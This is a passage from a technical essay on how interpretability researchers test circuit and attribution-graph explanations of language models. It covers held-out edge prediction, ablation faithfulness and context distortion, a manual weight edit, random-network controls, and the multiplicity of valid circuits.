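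Next, the researchers need prompts on which the connections could appear. Most features are active too rarely to appear in a random sample of a few thousand short texts, so for each pair they pick a held-out text on which the source feature is active, without checking the target. They cut the text off at that token, draw the first model's graph, and record whether the target is also active there and whether the edge survives pruning. The numbers in this table are invented.

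| List of 1,000 pairs | Target also active | Edge survives pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Large weight in both models | 420 | 240 |
| Equally large weight, in the first model only | 180 | 100 |
| Ordinary weight | 150 | 15 |

The chosen pairs produce 240 edges, while pairs with equally large weights that failed to replicate produce 100. With 1,000 independent pairs per list, chance would rarely produce a difference above about 35. The extra 140 edges arise because the chosen features are active together more often. Once both features are active, about 57% of edges survive pruning in the first list and 56% in the second, as expected when the weights are the same size. Pairs with ordinary weights are a misleading baseline. The chosen pairs produce 16 times as many edges as they do, but the pairs that failed to replicate also produce many more, mostly because their edges are larger and so survive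 pruning. If the chosen pairs had produced 105 edges instead of 240, the researchers would have had to conclude that agreement between models did not help them predict which connections operate.

Passing this test would show that the weights contain information about connections on prompts nobody has examined. But two features that respond to the same word could still produce a false pass, since both models may have such a pair. Matching the lists for the similarity of the two features' encoder vectors would reduce this problem. The test also covers only direct, positive connections. For negative weights, researchers would need to predict that the target is inactive more often than in matched pairs, because successful inhibition leaves no edge to count. For connections through an attention head, they would also need to predict where the head attends.

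### Recovering mechanisms that researchers already know

A constructed network tests the method instead of any particular graph. Stochastic parameter decomposition passed such tests by recovering the known parts of toy networks. Bayat Makou and colleagues took a useful precaution with small transformers that followed two rules. Before searching for circuits, they removed groups of components directly and confirmed, in six trained models, that the rules relied on different groups.

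A method can pass a test on a constructed network only because researchers adjusted its settings until the known answer appeared. This shows that some setting works, but not how to choose it when the answer is unknown. Researchers should fix the settings in advance, or choose them by a measure they could also use on an ordinary language model. Constructed networks may also lack the backup mechanisms and interference found in models trained on text.

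Another problem is that the score used to judge circuits can lead researchers to reject the right one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using ten tasks from InterpBench, a collection of partly synthetic networks with known computations. The known circuits had between 72 and 587 edges and reproduced at least 97.33% of the intact networks' answers on held-out prompts. The researchers replaced some parts of each known circuit with other parts of the network, keeping the size the same, and compared the altered circuits with the original.

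On one task, with all excluded signals set to zero, the worse circuit got a higher score on the usual faithfulness measure than the known circuit in 71.7% of comparisons. On average, the higher-scoring circuit agreed with the intact network 61 percentage points less often than the known one did. An algorithm that maximised this score could find the known mechanism and then discard it for a worse one.

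Even in these networks, the known answer depends on the choice of units. InterpBench specifies which nodes to keep, but Geng and colleagues found that copying only the listed edges could leave out contributions the circuit needs, so they had to keep every outgoing connection from each node. Passing a node-level test therefore doesn't show that a method has found the right edges.

### Ablating everything outside the graph

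The standard final test in circuit research is to ablate everything outside the circuit, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, defines faithfulness by this test. Researchers replace the excluded signals with zeros, averages or values from another prompt, then check whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the remaining parts can produce the behaviour under that replacement. For transcoder graphs, researchers must also decide whether to keep the error nodes. Keeping them lets unexplained computations contribute to the result, but removing them changes the model before researchers exclude any features.

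The replacement can also make the remaining parts behave differently, which Geng and colleagues call context distortion. Suppose a neuron is active only when its input exceeds 2, and on a given prompt it receives 4 from inside the circuit and −3 from outside. Its total input is 1, so it is inactive in the complete model. Setting the outside signals to zero raises its input to 4 and activates it. The circuit may then pass the test because of a neuron that is inactive on that prompt in the complete model.

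Geng and colleagues also altered published circuits in pretrained language models to see how much the replacement matters. The table shows how often the worse of two altered circuits of equal size got the better faithfulness score.

| Task | Values from another prompt | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Completing a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
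| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the year task, the score did no better than a coin toss when excluded signals were set to zero. However, the researchers always used signals from another prompt in place of the excluded ones when judging which circuit was worse, which gives the first column an advantage. The faithfulness score also compares whole sets of output probabilities, while the check counts matching answers. A tiny change in probabilities can change the top answer, so some disagreement is unsurprising.

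The problem also affected circuits found by search algorithms. Among circuits from four algorithms, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even when the excluded signals came from another prompt. Restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of 100 selected mistakes. This is good evidence that context distortion contributes to the mistakes, but because the researchers selected the cases, the result doesn't show what share of all mistakes the distortion causes.

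A low score also has to be compared with a baseline. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that randomly built circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice benchmarks, as did the complements of the discovered circuits (all the edges not in the circuit). A score of 0.2 on these benchmarks is therefore no evidence that a discovered circuit is better than a random one.

A graph is much less likely to pass the test falsely if researchers search for the most damaging combination of excluded parts. The six-node "princess" graph failed under this search, and even the 150-node graph did not pass convincingly.

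### Editing the weights

An edit to the weights applies to every prompt, so it can test whether an explanation holds beyond the prompts that suggested it. In a complete test, researchers would state in advance what the edit will change and what it will leave alone. Bushnaq and colleagues tried a simple version, editing their decomposed language model so that it completed every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o".

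The difficulty is that characters such as ":" and "=" have many other uses. Always predicting "o" after a colon would ruin ordinary text. In the second matrix of the third MLP layer, the researchers found six subcomponents that were active on the first character of emoticons and had little or no activity elsewhere, including on the same characters in other contexts. They edited one of the six, number 2359. They kept its read direction $v$, but replaced its write direction $u$ with one that promotes the token "o". For an input $x$ to the matrix, the edit changes the matrix's output by

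$$-(v \cdot x)\left(u + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o \rVert}\right),$$

where $u_o$ is the direction that raises the logit of "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's reading, $v \cdot x$, is negative on emoticons.

With an $\alpha$ of 3, a hypothetical reading of −2 on an emoticon would add 6 units in the direction of "o", while a reading of −0.05 elsewhere would add only 0.15. The formula is exact for every input because nothing before this matrix has changed, but the response of the one layer after it is harder to predict.

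The edit raised the probability of "o" as intended. To measure side effects, the researchers compared the edited model's output probabilities with the original's on two sets of tokens. The first set was the 20 tokens before and after each token on which the subcomponent was important. The second was tokens from the whole dataset on which it was not important.

They compared the edit with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a weight matrix. They trained the adapters to predict "o" at the right places and to leave nearby predictions unchanged, using either 10 or 947 examples. At a given level of success with "o", the adapters compared with the manual edit as follows:

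| Adapter | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects across the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 10 examples | Smaller than the manual edit's | Not smaller |
| Trained on 947 examples | Smaller | Smaller |

The manual edit needed no training examples of its own, but with enough data, adapters trained in the ordinary way did better on both measures. The adapters also benefited from the decomposition, since the researchers used the subcomponent's importance to find the training examples.

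Bushnaq and colleagues call the investigation very preliminary and say "the example is cherry picked". They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them. The edit's success is good evidence that the read direction distinguishes emoticons from other text, but it doesn't show what the subcomponent used to contribute, because the researchers discarded the original write direction. Any vector that detected emoticons equally well might have worked.

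Deleting a subcomponent tests its original contribution more directly. On the text "<u,v", the two subcomponents with the largest positive edges to ">" were both in MLP layers. Deleting one lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, deleting the other lowered it to 0.243, and deleting both lowered it to 0.046. Much of the probability moved to other tokens such as ")", which suggests that the model still predicted a closing bracket but could no longer determine which kind. However, these results come from a single prompt.

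The test has to measure side effects, because an edit can break the predicted behaviour by damaging the model in general, which is weaker evidence that the graph has found structure in the weights. In the same graph, deleting one subcomponent in the last attention layer essentially destroyed the prediction, probably because this subcomponent sets the typical size of activations for later parts of the model.

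In a fuller test, researchers could use a graph's edges to predict how deleting one subcomponent will change the activations and outputs on thousands of new texts, including texts where they expect no change. They could then edit the weights once and compare the predictions with the results. They would choose the subcomponents at random instead of picking the clearest examples.

### Networks with random weights

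Any of these tests is weaker evidence if a network that has learned nothing can pass it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked for this problem with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They made randomised copies of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one kind of copy, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original.

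They trained autoencoders on the activations of each version, then used a language model to describe 100 features per autoencoder and test the descriptions. In the main test, the language model judged from a description whether the tokens marked in a text were the right ones. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for trained and randomised networks were similar. As a further check, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance, which showed that the test could produce low scores.

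Random networks can produce readable features because their inputs already have structure. Suppose the vector for a piece of text is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list with few nonzero entries and the columns of $D$ are feature directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

A random layer can change the directions that represent features while keeping the same few features present. An autoencoder may therefore recover features such as "this token is Texas" that come from the text rather than from training. Heap and colleagues show in toy networks that random layers can preserve or even increase this structure, but they don't establish how much this explains their results.

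This means that readable nodes in an attribution graph are weak evidence of a learned mechanism. Recurring edges may be weak evidence too. A random MLP layer might turn the vector for "Texas" into a different but fairly consistent vector, and a transcoder could learn a feature for each vector. The edge between those features would recur on many texts about Texas, and someone could predict it from the transcoder's weights. Two random networks might have matching connections of this kind, so the held-out design above should also be run on randomised copies. If the copies also produced nearly 240 edges, the result would be little evidence of structure learned in training. Heap and colleagues did not test transcoders or graphs, so we don't know how well graphs would do.

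Defenders of circuit analysis can reply that better measures do distinguish trained networks from randomised ones. Heap and colleagues found one themselves, the variety of tokens that activate a feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, whereas in randomised models they mostly kept responding to one or a few. The researchers explicitly do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing useful from trained models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for features in the raw dimensions of activations, reports a successful control. In randomised versions of two models, none of 175 candidates reached the required score. In a third, 11 did, but a separate search found only one apparent feature, and its tokens had no common meaning.

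Comparison with a random network is still needed as a control, even though a random network has no useful behaviour to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work in which circuit searches and other causal methods produced explanations even for random networks. Tests that change the model's answers are still preferable, because they depend on the model having useful behaviour. For example, suppressing "Texas" neurons in Llama made it name the capitals of other states, and a network that can't name capitals can't produce that result.

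That paper is named after a study in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show responses to photographs. It recommends treating a random network as the null hypothesis, so an explanation of a trained network has to do better than one obtained from a random network. It also suggests randomising only part of a model or using a partly trained version. For a graph, keeping the token embeddings and randomising the layers would show how much of the graph comes from the embeddings alone.

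### Several explanations for one behaviour

A test can leave researchers with too many explanations of a trained network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed.

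They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. On average, there were about 536 ways to interpret all of a circuit's neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 across all the circuits. A single neuron can easily fit more than one interpretation. For example, if a neuron's activation is the sum of the two inputs, it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", but AND if we count only 2.

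The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. They tested just two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Each match had to correctly predict what happened when the researchers changed the neurons' values, so even causal experiments didn't settle which algorithm the network used.

Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four tasks.

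These results limit what the ablation test can prove. If many circuits still work after everything else is removed, passing the test can't show that any one of them is the mechanism. An attribution graph is less arbitrary in one respect, because a formula determines its edges once researchers have fixed the transcoder and the prompt. The ambiguity comes from their choice of transcoder, pruning threshold and node labels. When a model adds numbers, for example, graphs show features that act like entries in a lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with other evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. They warn that transcoders can break up such geometric structures even while reproducing the right outputs.

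One answer is that explanations don't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a model might not need a single true account. They compare this to the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which assume different things but make the same predictions. This answer holds only as far as researchers have tested the predictions, as Drori's pronoun circuits showed.

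Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would solve the problem, and suggest a stricter test, in which an explanation must also account for the parts it leaves out. Adversarial ablation is one way to do this, and would probably eliminate many of the 85 XOR circuits, which were only required to work when everything else was removed at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions when several mechanisms can each produce the behaviour.

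Defenders can also question whether the toy results apply to language models. XOR has only four inputs, so it places few constraints on a circuit, while a language model has to handle far more varied inputs with the same weights. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this difference but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show that it does. The Pythia circuits suggest that it persists in some form, although most of the alternatives there seemed to perform the same computation. If two explanations of a language model imply different effects for a weight edit, researchers can make the edit and compare the result with each prediction.
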